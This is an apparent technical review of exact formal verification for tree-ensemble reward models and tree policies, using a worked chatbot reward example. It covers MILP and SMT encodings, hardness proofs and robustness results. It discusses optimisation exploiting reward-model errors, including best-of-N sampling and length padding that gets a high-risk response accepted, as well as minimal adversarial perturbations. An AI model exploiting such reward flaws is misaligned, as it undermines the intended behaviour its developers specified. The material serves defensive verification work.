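# Exactly checking safety properties of tree-structured reward and policy models

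## Tree models of reward and policy, and what an exact check proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves on every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The avionics industry already relies on formal verification for critical flight software. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, report that research on verifying machine-learned models has focused mostly on neural networks, and that researchers at first passed over single decision trees because these were much easier to verify. Sums of many trees are harder to verify, but like single trees they divide the input space into finitely many boxes and have a constant output on each. Because of this structure, a program can answer many questions about such a model exactly, by either proving that the desired property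 holds or finding a concrete input on which it fails.

A tree can represent an AI system's policy or its reward model. A policy maps the observed state to an action. A reward model scores a state, an action or a response, and developers train or select a policy to maximise that score. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, describe the reward as a proxy for the true quality of behaviour. A proxy can be wrong on inputs that nobody checked, and optimisation tends to find those inputs. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger N may make it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors. A small region of inputs with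 too high a reward may hardly affect average accuracy and still shift the policy towards it, which is a reason to want statements about all inputs.

### Trees, boxes and ensembles

An axis-aligned decision tree computes its output through a series of tests of the form xᵢ ≤ θ, each comparing one feature of the input with a fixed threshold. An input that passes a test goes to the node's left child, and one that fails goes to the right child, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a constant output value. This definition excludes oblique trees, whose tests combine several features. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) also exclude them in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* and remark that ensemble classifiers seldom use them.

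The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, with one interval for each feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute these boxes from the root down, starting with the whole input space. A node with the test xᵢ ≤ θ splits only the interval for feature i. The left child gets the part of the box up to and including θ, and the right child gets the part above θ. The leaf boxes cover the input space without overlapping, so a tree is equivalent to a list of boxes, each with a value.

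A tree ensemble is a model whose output is the sum of the leaf values that an input reaches in several trees:

f(x) = T1(x) + T2(x) + … + TK(x)

Random forests and gradient-boosted ensembles both fit this form. A random forest trains each tree independently, on a random subset of the features, and combines the results by voting or averaging. Dividing every leaf value by the number of trees turns an average into a sum. Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) describes each step as fitting a new tree to improve the current model under a chosen loss function, then adding that tree to the sum. A checker uses only the trained trees and their leaf values, so this difference in training doesn't affect it. For a yes-or-no decision, the model compares the sum with a threshold, usually zero.

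In a tree policy, each leaf holds an action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate a neural network. They chose trees because trees can represent complex policies but are structured enough to verify efficiently. The SYMPOL method, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), instead trains the policy tree directly. A policy can also be an ensemble of boosted trees, as in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the sum of the trees' outputs determines the probability of each action. Researchers have also learned reward trees from human preferences, for flying aircraft in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) and for language-model responses in a project by Li (2025).

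### A running example

Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's response on helpfulness h, risk r and length l, each between 0 and 10. The reward is R = T1 + T2.

T1 tests risk (r) and helpfulness (h). If r ≤ 4, its value is 1 when h ≤ 5 and 3 otherwise. If r > 4, its value is −3 when h ≤ 5 and −1 otherwise.

T2 tests length l and risk r. Its value is 0 if l ≤ 6. For longer responses, it is 1 if r ≤ 7 and 2 if r > 7.

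The system accepts a response when R > 0. T1 looks sensible because it rewards helpfulness and penalises risk. T2 is flawed because it gives long responses a bonus, which is larger when the risk is high. A bias toward length is a realistic flaw. When Li fitted small trees to the preference judgements of various language models, the tree for Llama-3.1-8B had verbosity at its root, while the tree for human judgements had helpfulness.

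A proof about a reward tree does not cover how the tree's inputs are computed. Li's own reward model, for example, is a tree of depth 3 over the differences between two responses in helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a neural network predicts those five ratings from the text. Similarly, a proof about R covers every combination of h, r and l, but not the step that turns a text into those three numbers. If that step assigns a dangerous response a risk of 1, the response may still get a high reward, even though every theorem about R remains true.

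### Proofs, counterexamples, bounds and tests

A property is a precise statement about a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. Checkers usually work on its negation by searching for an input that breaks the property. Such an input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it. If the checker establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property. For policies, Bastani and colleagues state that a controller is correct if and only if the negation of its correctness formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of values makes the negation true.

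A checker is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many useful checkers are sound but incomplete because they gain speed by abstraction, which replaces the exact behaviour with a simpler set that contains it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes to track the states that a tree policy can reach. The boxes contain every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. A "safe" verdict from the verifier is therefore always a proof, but it may also return "unsafe" for a policy that is safe.

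Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound only for an idealised program that computes with real numbers, while actual programs round. In a tree ensemble, the threshold tests involve no rounding but adding the leaf values does, so a proof over the real numbers could fail for the running program if the sum is extremely close to the decision threshold.

Some methods return a bound instead of an exact value. For example, the robustness radius is the size of the smallest change to a given input that changes the model's decision. An attack searches for any small change that works, and the size of the change it finds is an upper bound on the radius. If the attack finds nothing, that proves nothing about the radius. A sound verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size alters the decision. Chen and colleagues compared both bounds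 with the exact radius for a boosted ensemble trained on a diabetes dataset, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1. Over 500 inputs, the attack's upper bound averaged 0.064, their own verifier's lower bound averaged 0.042, and the exact radius averaged 0.049.

A passed test is weaker still, as Kumar (2026) illustrates in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. The model, a tree ensemble built with XGBoost, predicts whether ground will spread sideways in an earthquake. It was 82.5% accurate on a dataset of 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Kumar then checked it against four physical requirements over the whole input domain, including that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, and the model violated all four. One requirement concerned weak shaking at sites far from a free face, such as a riverbank. Only four training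 observations lay in that region, so the accuracy figure is almost no evidence of how the model behaves there.

### Five properties

A local property concerns the inputs near one given input. A global property concerns every input in a domain X, or every pair of inputs. Of the five properties below, only robustness is local.

An output bound limits the reward, often under a condition C:

for all x in X: if C(x), then R(x) ≤ c

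Kumar's rule that a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres must never receive a positive score has this form. A natural requirement for the running example is that the system never accept a high-risk response, meaning R ≤ 0 whenever r > 7. The model violates this requirement at h = 8, r = 9, l = 9, where T1 contributes −1 and T2 contributes 2, so the reward is 1.

Robustness at an input x₀ means that small changes leave the decision d as it was:

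for all x in X with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: d(x) = d(x₀)

The norm ‖·‖ determines how the size of a change is measured. Kantchelian and colleagues treat four cases: the number of changed features (L0), the sum of the changes (L1), the straight-line distance (L2) and the largest change in any one feature (L∞). The choice matters because a change to a single feature can be tiny under L0 and huge under the others. In the example, the response h = 8, r = 2, l = 3 has reward 3. Under L∞, changes of up to 2 leave r at 4 or below and h at 6 or above, so T1 stays at 3 and the system still accepts. Any larger allowance lets r pass 4, which lowers the reward to −1, so the robustness radius is 2.

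Monotonicity in feature i means that raising this feature, with the others fixed, never moves the output the wrong way. For a feature that should raise the reward:

for all x, x′ in X with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features equal: R(x) ≤ R(x′)

The reward R is monotone in helpfulness h, because crossing h = 5 from below raises T1 by 2 on both sides of its risk test, and T2 does not test h. R should also never increase with risk r, but with h = 8 and l = 9, raising r from 6 to 8 increases the reward from 0 to 1. Because a counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, give their solver two copies of the ensemble, one for each input, and add constraints that link the copies.

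Insensitivity to a set S of features means that these features alone cannot change the output by more than a tolerance ε:

for all x, x′ in X that agree outside S: |R(x) − R(x′)| ≤ ε

A checker can also apply the property to decisions, with d(x) = d(x′) in place of the inequality. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity, the opposite property, as the existence of a pair that breaks the inequality, and also allows a limit on the distance between the two inputs. The paper is motivated by fairness, with S holding attributes such as race or gender. For a reward model, S might hold length. In the example, length can shift the reward by at most 2, because T1 does not use it and T2 ranges from 0 to 2. That is enough to change a decision. At h = 8 and r = 9, padding the response from l = 3 to l = 9 raises the reward from −1 to 1, so the system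 accepts a risky response it would otherwise reject.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) calls global properties overly conservative because they ignore which inputs are likely given the data. It cites an evaluation in which insensitivity to fixed features could be verified only for models deliberately trained to have it. This objection has less force for a reward under optimisation pressure, where unlikely inputs are the main concern, but it does apply to inputs that cannot exist. Devos and colleagues warn that a solver can produce exceedingly large outputs by combining tree paths that are logically compatible but violate known facts about the data, such as that exactly one of several category indicators is on. Writing those facts into X fixes this, but the proof then depends on their being true.

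Closed-loop safety concerns a policy π running in its environment. Let f be the function that gives the next state from the current state and action, S₀ the set of possible starting states, and n the number of steps:

for all s₀ in S₀ and all t ≤ n: sₜ is in the safe set, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

König and colleagues use this bounded form, but the property can also require safety at every future step. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that this property differs from any claim about single decisions. A policy that is robust at every time step may still reach an unsafe state, because errors compound. The check therefore needs a model of the environment, and its result is only as reliable as that model.

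For example, suppose the state is a number s, the policy adds 1 when s ≤ 5 and subtracts 1 otherwise, and every run starts in [4, 6]. The policy's only threshold splits this interval in two. States in [4, 5] move to [5, 6], and states in (5, 6] move to (4, 5]. Every state is therefore still in [4, 6] after one step, so by induction the run never leaves that interval.

### Checking one tree

For a single tree, one can answer most of these questions directly from the list of leaf boxes. T1 has four boxes, with values 1, 3, −3 and −1, so its maximum is 3 and its minimum is −3, and any input in the corresponding box attains them. To check an output bound under a condition on the features, such as r > 7, one keeps the boxes that contain an input satisfying the condition and takes their largest value. Checking monotonicity and insensitivity takes more work because it requires comparing pairs of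 boxes, but the work still grows only with the square of the number of leaves.

Computing the robustness radius takes one pass through the list. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the given input to the box of each leaf with a different decision. A feature contributes zero if its value falls inside the box's interval for that feature, and otherwise contributes the distance to the interval's nearer end. Under L∞, the distance to a box is the largest of these contributions, and the radius is the smallest distance to any of these boxes.

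Suppose T1 is used alone, an input is accepted when T1 > 0, and the input is h = 8, r = 2, l = 3. Two leaves lead to rejection. The box with r > 4 and h ≤ 5 requires r to rise by 2 and h to fall by 3, so its distance is 3. The box with r > 4 and h > 5 requires only that r rise by 2, so its distance is 2, which is the radius. For a tree with n nodes and d features, computing all the boxes takes time proportional to n × d. Chen and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to n by computing the distances while walking down the tree.

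### Checking a sum of trees

An input to R reaches one leaf in T1 and one in T2, and the reward is the sum of the two leaves' values. With four leaves in one tree and three in the other, there are 12 pairs. A pair can occur only if the two leaves' boxes overlap, meaning their intervals overlap in every feature. The overlap is also a box. The table gives the reward for each pair.

| | l ≤ 6 (T2 = 0) | l > 6, r ≤ 7 (T2 = 1) | l > 6, r > 7 (T2 = 2) |
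|---|---|---|---|
| r ≤ 4, h ≤ 5 (T1 = 1) | 1 | 2 | impossible |
| r ≤ 4, h > 5 (T1 = 3) | 3 | 4 | impossible |
| r > 4, h ≤ 5 (T1 = −3) | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| r > 4, h > 5 (T1 = −1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Ten of the 12 pairs can occur; the other two would require a risk that is both at most 4 and above 7. The true maximum of R is therefore 4, and the response with h = 8, r = 2 and l = 9 reaches it.

The maxima of the two trees are 3 and 2, so their sum is 5. Chen and colleagues use this sum of per-tree maxima as their simplest bound. It is sound because R never exceeds it, but here no input reaches both of the leaves that add up to 5. A checker that used only this bound could prove that R ≤ 5 but could not prove or refute the true statement that R ≤ 4.5.

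The shortcut's error depends on the question. The separate minima, −3 and 0, add up to −3, which is the exact minimum because the two boxes overlap. The shortcut also gives the exact maximum for responses with r > 7. That condition rules out the two leaves of T1 with r ≤ 4, and the remaining maxima, −1 and 2, add up to 1, the highest reward that a high-risk response can get.

VoTE, the tool in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), does this calculation exactly for any number of trees. It goes through the combinations of leaves that can occur together, checks the property on each, and stops with a counterexample at the first failure. This is difficult because there can be so many combinations. Devos and colleagues calculate that a small ensemble of ten trees with 64 leaves each has 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible combinations. Conflicts between boxes rule out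 many of them, just as they rule out two in the table above, but the checker has to find out which ones. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether an ensemble's output can ever be positive is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every ensemble unless P = NP.

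## Mixed-integer programming and the first hardness proof, 2016

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues published the NP-completeness proof together with a method that solves many instances of the same problem in practice. They wanted to compute a classifier's robustness radius, the distance from a given input to the nearest input that gets a different decision. They were interested in security, where a spammer looks for the smallest change that gets a message past a filter, but the proof and the method apply to any sum of trees, including one used as a reward model.

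### The reduction from 3-SAT

3-SAT is an NP-complete problem in logic. An instance is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", each with three true-or-false variables, any of which may be negated. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into a tree ensemble whose output is positive for some input exactly when such an assignment exists.

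Each logical variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables one after another. An "or" clause is false only when all three of its parts are false, so exactly one path through the tree corresponds to a false clause. If the list has m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m, and the other three leaves have the value 1.

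If an assignment makes all the clauses true, every tree contributes 1 and the sum is m, which is positive. If any clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees add at most m − 1, so the sum is at most −1. For example, suppose the two clauses are "a or b or c" and "not-a or b or not-c". Setting a and b to true satisfies both, and the output is 2. Setting all three variables to false makes the first clause false, and the output is −2 + 1 = −1.

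Building the ensemble takes time proportional to the length of the list. A fast method for deciding whether an ensemble's output can be positive would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Computing the robustness radius is at least as hard in any norm, because finding the nearest input with a different decision also determines whether one exists.

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the trees encode a logic puzzle. Training algorithms do not build trees this way, and Kantchelian and colleagues left open whether trained ensembles are easy to check in practice. Limiting tree size does not remove the worst case, because the trees in the construction have only four leaves each. The difficulty comes from many trees testing the same features.

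Proving that a reward never exceeds some bound can take far more computation than refuting it. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but there is no known kind of certificate that is always short for showing that no counterexample exists.

### From trees to linear constraints

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose MILP solvers existed long before anyone applied them to trees. Kantchelian and colleagues translated the robustness question into a MILP and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

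The program does not need the features' actual values. The output depends only on which tests an input passes, so there is one variable p for each distinct test xᵢ ≤ θ, equal to 1 if the input passes and 0 if it fails. Nodes with the same test share a variable, even across trees. If a feature has thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θ_K, a value that is below one threshold is also below all the larger ones, which gives the ordering constraints

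p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K

Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The leaf variables of each tree must sum to 1. Further constraints make the leaves agree with the tests. At the root, the variables of all the leaves on the left must sum to the root's p, because every input passes through the root and goes left exactly when it passes the test. An input may never get to an inner node, so there the constraint is weaker:

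sum of the leaf variables on the left ≤ p ≤ 1 − sum of the leaf variables on the right

If p is 0, no leaf on the left can be active, and if p is 1, no leaf on the right can be. Once every p is 0 or 1, these constraints leave exactly one possible leaf in each tree. The leaf variables can therefore be continuous, so the solver does not need to branch on them.

The model's output is the sum of each leaf's value times its variable, so it is linear in the leaf variables. An output constraint such as "the sum is at most 0" restricts the search to inputs with the other decision. Constraints can also encode known facts about the data. For example, if exactly one of K indicator features must be on, and each p variable equals 1 when its indicator is off, the K variables must sum to K − 1.

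To find the robustness radius, the program minimises the distance from the given input. The smallest change that puts a feature in another interval moves it to that interval's nearer end, so each feature's contribution to the objective has only K + 1 possible values, which a weighted sum of its p variables can reproduce. The contribution is the distance moved for L1, the squared distance for L2, and 1 for L0 whenever the feature leaves its interval. For these three norms, the program minimises the sum of the contributions over all features. For L∞, it minimises an extra variable b, which must be at least as large as the distance each feature moves.

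### The program for the running example

The reward R = T1 + T2 uses four distinct tests. Let p₁ stand for r ≤ 4, p₂ for r ≤ 7, p₃ for h ≤ 5 and p₄ for l ≤ 6. The leaves of T1 have variables u₁ to u₄ and values 1, 3, −3 and −1. The leaves of T2 have variables v₁ to v₃ and values 0, 1 and 2. To find the highest reward, the solver maximises

u₁ + 3u₂ − 3u₃ − u₄ + v₂ + 2v₃

under these constraints:

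| Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₂ | a risk of at most 4 is also at most 7 |
| u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = 1 | one active leaf in T1 |
| v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1 | one active leaf in T2 |
| u₁ + u₂ = p₁ | root of T1 |
| u₁ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − u₂ | test of h when r ≤ 4 |
| u₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − u₄ | test of h when r > 4 |
| v₁ = p₄ | root of T2 |
| v₂ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − v₃ | test of r when l > 6 |

Each p is 0 or 1, and the u and v variables lie between 0 and 1. The best solution has p₁ = p₂ = 1 and p₃ = p₄ = 0, which activates u₂ and v₂ and gives a reward of 4. The solver cannot combine the leaves worth 3 and 2, because u₂ = 1 forces p₁ = 1, the ordering constraint then forces p₂ = 1, and the last line of the table keeps v₃ at 0. Adding the constraint p₂ = 0 restricts the search to high-risk responses and lowers the maximum to 1.

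Now take the response h = 6, r = 3.8, l = 5, which has a reward of 3. To find its robustness radius under L∞, the solver minimises b under the same constraints and four more:

u₁ + 3u₂ − 3u₃ − u₄ + v₂ + 2v₃ ≤ 0

b ≥ 0.2(1 − p₁) + 3(1 − p₂)

b ≥ p₃

b ≥ 1 − p₄

The first line requires the system to reject the changed response. The second gives the size of changes in risk. Moving r just above 4 is a change of 0.2, and moving it just above 7 is a change of 3.2. Lowering h to 5 and raising l past 6 are each a change of 1. The optimum is b = 0.2, with p₁ = p₃ = 0 and p₂ = p₄ = 1, where the reward is −1. Because only one feature changes, the L1 and L2 radii are also 0.2, while the L0 radius is 1.

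Strictly speaking, 0.2 is an infimum, a limit that no counterexample reaches. At r = 4 exactly, the response passes the test and the system accepts it, but it rejects the response at any higher value. Kantchelian and colleagues handle such cases by adding a guard value of 10⁻⁴ to the distance, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. The reported radius is exact only to within about that amount.

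### Branch and bound

Solvers find the optimum by branch and bound. They first drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program they can solve quickly. This relaxation still allows every solution to the original problem, so its optimum bounds the original optimum.

The relaxation already gives the exact maximum reward in the example. T1 contributes at most 4p₁ − 1 and T2 at most 2 − p₂, even when the variables are fractions. Since p₁ ≤ p₂, the sum is at most 1 + 3p₁, which is at most 4. This proves that R ≤ 4, whereas adding the trees' separate maxima gave only R ≤ 5.

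The relaxation of the robustness program is looser. Its optimum is 0.125, with p₁ = 0.375 and p₃ = 0.125, values that no actual response can have. The solver then branches on p₁. If p₁ = 1, the reward is at least 1, so the output constraint fails, which closes this branch. If p₁ = 0, the objective is at least 0.2, and the solution above attains it. Together, the two branches prove that the radius is 0.2.

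In a large program, the solver splits branches repeatedly. It keeps the best genuine solution found so far and discards any branch whose bound is no better. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of p variables.

A solver stopped before it finishes can still settle some requirements. Suppose it is maximising a reward R, and has found an input with reward 3.2 and proved an upper bound of 3.9. This proves R ≤ 3.9 and refutes R ≤ 3, but leaves a requirement such as R ≤ 3.5 undecided because its limit lies between the two values. A developer who only needs to check one limit can therefore stop the solver as soon as the bound is at or below that limit or the solver finds an input whose reward exceeds it. When the solver is computing a robustness radius, the bound is a certified lower limit on the radius and the best solution found is an actual counterexample.

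### Robustness on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues tried the method on the task of telling a 2 from a 6 in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 grey-scale pixels, used as features that vary independently between 0 and 1. The training set had 11,876 images. The models included a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees with depths of up to 22. The comparison also included two linear classifiers, a neural network with three hidden layers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a classifier made of 60 linear pieces. The linear classifiers had a test error of 1.5%, and all the others had 0.20% or 0.25%.

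For each of 100 test images that every model classified correctly, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would flip the decision. The two tree ensembles were the least robust under all four norms, and under L1 and L2 the changes needed were negligible. The support vector machine appeared to be the most robust.

The solver found exact radii for the trees, the linear classifiers and the piecewise-linear classifier, so a weak attack can't explain the trees' low rank among those models. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers had only attacks, so the true radii may be smaller than those reported. The boosted ensemble classified 99.75% of the test images correctly, but alterations too small to matter to a person still changed its decision.

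Kantchelian and colleagues developed adversarial boosting to harden the boosted model. In each round, a fast approximate search changes up to 28 pixels of every training image to push the current model towards the wrong answer. The search changes one pixel at a time, choosing the one with the largest effect, which it finds by walking down each tree and tracking which single-pixel changes lead to which leaf. The next tree then trains on the original images and that round's altered images, which keep their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images. Its trees had depth 6, and its test error was 0.20%.

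After a day on a six-core machine, the solver's branch-and-bound search on the hardened model was still opening new branches. The researchers instead started the solver from the approximate search's solution and recorded the best solution it had found after an hour. By this measure, the hardened model was the most robust of all under L0, the norm that adversarial boosting targets, but considerably less robust than the original boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞.

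The evidence for the loss of robustness is stronger than the evidence for the gain. The recorded distances are upper bounds, so the solver may have missed a closer counterexample under L0. But wherever the upper bound for the hardened model is below the original model's exact radius, the radius has certainly shrunk. Hardening a reward model against large changes to a few features can evidently make it more vulnerable to small changes across many.

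### Maximising an ensemble's prediction

Mišić (2017) arrived at essentially the same constraints from a different problem in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*. Companies use tree ensembles to predict quantities such as the profit from a set of prices or the activity of a drug molecule, and then want to find the input with the highest prediction. Mišić proved that this problem is NP-hard too, by a reduction from minimum vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes in a network that touch every link. The mixed-integer program can be applied to a reward model to find the input that a perfect optimiser would choose.

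On a laptop, Mišić solved the program to proven optimality for random forests of 500 trees trained on four datasets:

| Predicted quantity | Features | Leaves | Relaxation gap | Full program | Split generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permeability of a compound | 1,069 | 30,443 | 0.0% | 2.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Solubility of a compound | 228 | 159,639 | 0.0% | 178 s | 14 s |
| Strength of concrete | 8 | 145,262 | 2.2% | 847 s | 32 s |
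| Quality of red wine | 11 | 162,936 | 4.5% | 1,160 s | 788 s |

The relaxation gap, the amount by which the relaxation overestimates the true maximum, is small because each constraint covers all the leaves on one side of a test together. Mišić compared this formulation with a standard alternative that constrains each leaf separately. The alternative's relaxation overestimated the maximum for the wine forest by about 12,000%, and the solver using it finished only two of 20 ensembles of various sizes within 30 minutes.

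Split generation, in the last column, starts with only some of the constraints for the tests. Whenever the solver proposes a solution, a procedure follows the corresponding input down each tree and adds any violated constraints it finds. Many constraints are never needed because they concern parts of a tree that no promising input reaches.

Mišić also gives a bound that takes less computation because it keeps only the tests down to some depth d. Below that depth, the solver can pick the best remaining leaf, so the bound is never lower than the true maximum, and it falls towards that maximum as d increases. This is an abstraction in the verification sense, so if the maximum at depth 5 is under a required limit, the full ensemble's maximum is too.

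The largest test used forests of 100 trees trained on 15 drug-molecule datasets from Merck, each with thousands of features. Split generation found a proven optimum for 13 datasets within two hours and stopped with gaps of 0.27% and 2.15% on the other two. A local search that improved one feature at a time, run from ten starting points, ended between 5% and 26% below the best solution. Local search can therefore seriously underestimate the highest score a reward model can give.

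The number of leaves is a poor predictor of solving time. One of these forests had more than 850,000 leaves, and split generation took 97 seconds. The hardened digit model had at most 64,000 leaves, and the solver had not finished after a day, although the two programs had different objectives and ran on different versions of the software.

Mišić assumes that the ensemble predicts accurately at the input it recommends. That assumption is in doubt for a reward under optimisation pressure, and the drug results give a reason why. Mišić measured how similar each optimal molecule was to the training molecules by counting the trees in which the two reach the same leaf. In 12 of the 15 cases, even the most similar training molecule shared a leaf with the optimum in fewer than half of the trees. This novelty is welcome in drug design, but in a reward model it would mean that the highest score belongs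 to a combination of leaves that no training example reached.

### Tighter and faster programs

Researchers later used the 2016 program as an exact baseline for faster verifiers and adapted it to search for sensitive pairs of inputs. They still commonly use its leaf variables to place an ensemble inside a larger optimisation problem, as in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025). Much of the work on the encoding has tried to tighten its relaxation, since having fewer fractional solutions usually reduces branching.

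Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, found that Mišić's relaxation allows fractional solutions even for a single tree. Suppose a tree tests w ≤ 5 and then w ≤ 2. The relaxation allows an input that is half in the leaf between 2 and 5 and half in the leaf above 5. They propose a program that keeps the feature value w as a variable. If leaf k has the interval from aₖ to bₖ and the variable zₖ, the constraint for each feature is

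a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … ≤ w ≤ b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

For one tree, every corner of this relaxation is a whole-number solution, so a linear program alone finds the maximum. This is no longer true with several trees, but some of the benefit remains. On synthetic data with one to five features and up to 32 trees, the new program was three to four times faster on average than Mišić's. With 32 trees, it reached the 30-minute time limit in 32% of cases, compared with 76% for Mišić's.

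The advantage was less consistent on real data, where Mišić's program was sometimes faster when there were many features. Biggs and Perakis also found extra constraints that tightened Mišić's relaxation considerably but slowed the full search, probably because each constraint involves so many variables. Those constraints are still useful to someone who only needs a bound. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Tight mixed-integer optimization formulations for prescriptive trees*.

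*A Reciprocity Between Tree Ensemble Optimization and Multilinear Optimization* (2025) made a more theoretical advance, proving that each of these problems translates into the other without growing too much. Multilinear optimisation deals with functions that become linear once all variables but one are fixed. Tree ensembles fit this form because an input reaches a leaf if every feature lies in the right interval, so the leaf's variable is a product of yes-or-no variables, one for each feature. The paper uses the translation to derive new programs for tree ensembles. An earlier version of the work, in Kim's *Discrete Optimization Models and Techniques for Problems in Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics* (2022), reports tighter relaxations and shorter solution times than existing tree formulations. The experiments concern transport networks with costs modelled by trees, so they do not show how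 much a robustness check would gain.

Another option is to replace the MILP solver. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, in which a solver works directly with finite sets of options and logical rules. The paper seeks the smallest change that would reverse a decision about a person, such as a refused loan, which is mathematically the same as the robustness problem. Each numerical feature has a single variable, the index of the interval it lies in, and the solver repeatedly removes intervals that conflict with the choices made so far.

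They compared this with a MILP that Parmentier and Vidal published in 2021, using ten datasets and ensembles of 100 trees with a depth of at most 5. Both methods found proven optima for more than 99% of the queries within 15 minutes per query. On forests that average their trees' scores, the median time per query was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds for constraint programming, depending on the dataset, and between 5.8 and 61.9 seconds for the MILP. Much of that difference came from building the program, and solver time alone was about equal, so a developer who checks many inputs against one fixed reward model would gain less from switching. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method for that situation that builds a geometric index of the ensemble in advance and then answers each query within milliseconds.

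Khouna and colleagues also measured how much longer solving takes when unrealistic inputs are excluded. They added an isolation forest, a set of random trees that separates unusual inputs from ordinary ones after only a few tests, and encoded its trees as a further constraint in the same program. This raised the share of nearest inputs that counted as plausible from between 18% and 96%, depending on the dataset, to 100%. The median time for constraint programming rose to between 9 and 43 seconds.

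## SMT solvers and abstraction refinement, 2019 to 2021

Mixed-integer programs express requirements as linear constraints, which is awkward for logical statements such as "if the risk is above 4, the reward is at most 0". In 2019, researchers began to check tree ensembles with SMT solvers, which accept such statements directly. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied. Around the same time, other researchers built checkers that compute with boxes of inputs, so they need no general-purpose solver.

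### An ensemble as a logical formula

SMT solvers accept terms of the form ite(c, a, b), short for "if c then a else b". A tree is a nest of these terms, one for each test. The running example becomes

t₁ = ite(r ≤ 4, ite(h ≤ 5, 1, 3), ite(h ≤ 5, −3, −1))

t₂ = ite(l ≤ 6, 0, ite(r ≤ 7, 1, 2))

R = t₁ + t₂

The formula also includes the domain, which here means that h, r and l lie between 0 and 10, and the negation of the property. To check the rule that r > 4 implies R ≤ 0, one adds

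r > 4 and R > 0

A result of "unsatisfiable" would prove the rule. The solver instead returns "satisfiable" and a counterexample, such as h = 6, r = 8, l = 7, which has a reward of 1. Every counterexample has h > 5, r > 7 and l > 6, because no other combination of leaves with r > 4 has a positive sum. Adding r ≤ 7 to the formula makes it unsatisfiable, which proves that the rule holds for all responses with a risk above 4 and up to 7.

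The solver treats each test as a true-or-false variable and searches through assignments, while an arithmetic procedure checks whether real numbers could produce them. Suppose the search makes r ≤ 4 true and r ≤ 7 false. The arithmetic procedure rejects this pair, and the solver records a rule that excludes it from then on. This rule is the ordering constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ from the mixed-integer program, but the SMT solver derives it only after the search violates it. SMT solvers generally have no counterpart to the relaxation, which bounds the sum over many combinations of leaves at once, so they tend to perform poorly when a property depends on the summed outputs of many trees.

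Published encodings differ in form but are logically equivalent. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) encodes each tree as a list of alternatives, one per leaf, each combining the tests on the path with the leaf's value. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) uses one implication per path, in which the results of the tests on that path imply the tree's value. Devos and colleagues use the nested form, which is more compact because it does not repeat for every leaf the tests near the root.

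### Robustness of boosted models

VeriGB, developed by Einziger and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs, checks robustness with the SMT solver Z3. Before building the formula, it removes every leaf that no allowed change to the input can reach. A boosted classifier with several classes sums the outputs of a separate set of trees for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. VeriGB checks each rival class in its own thread, and the first thread to find a counterexample stops the others.

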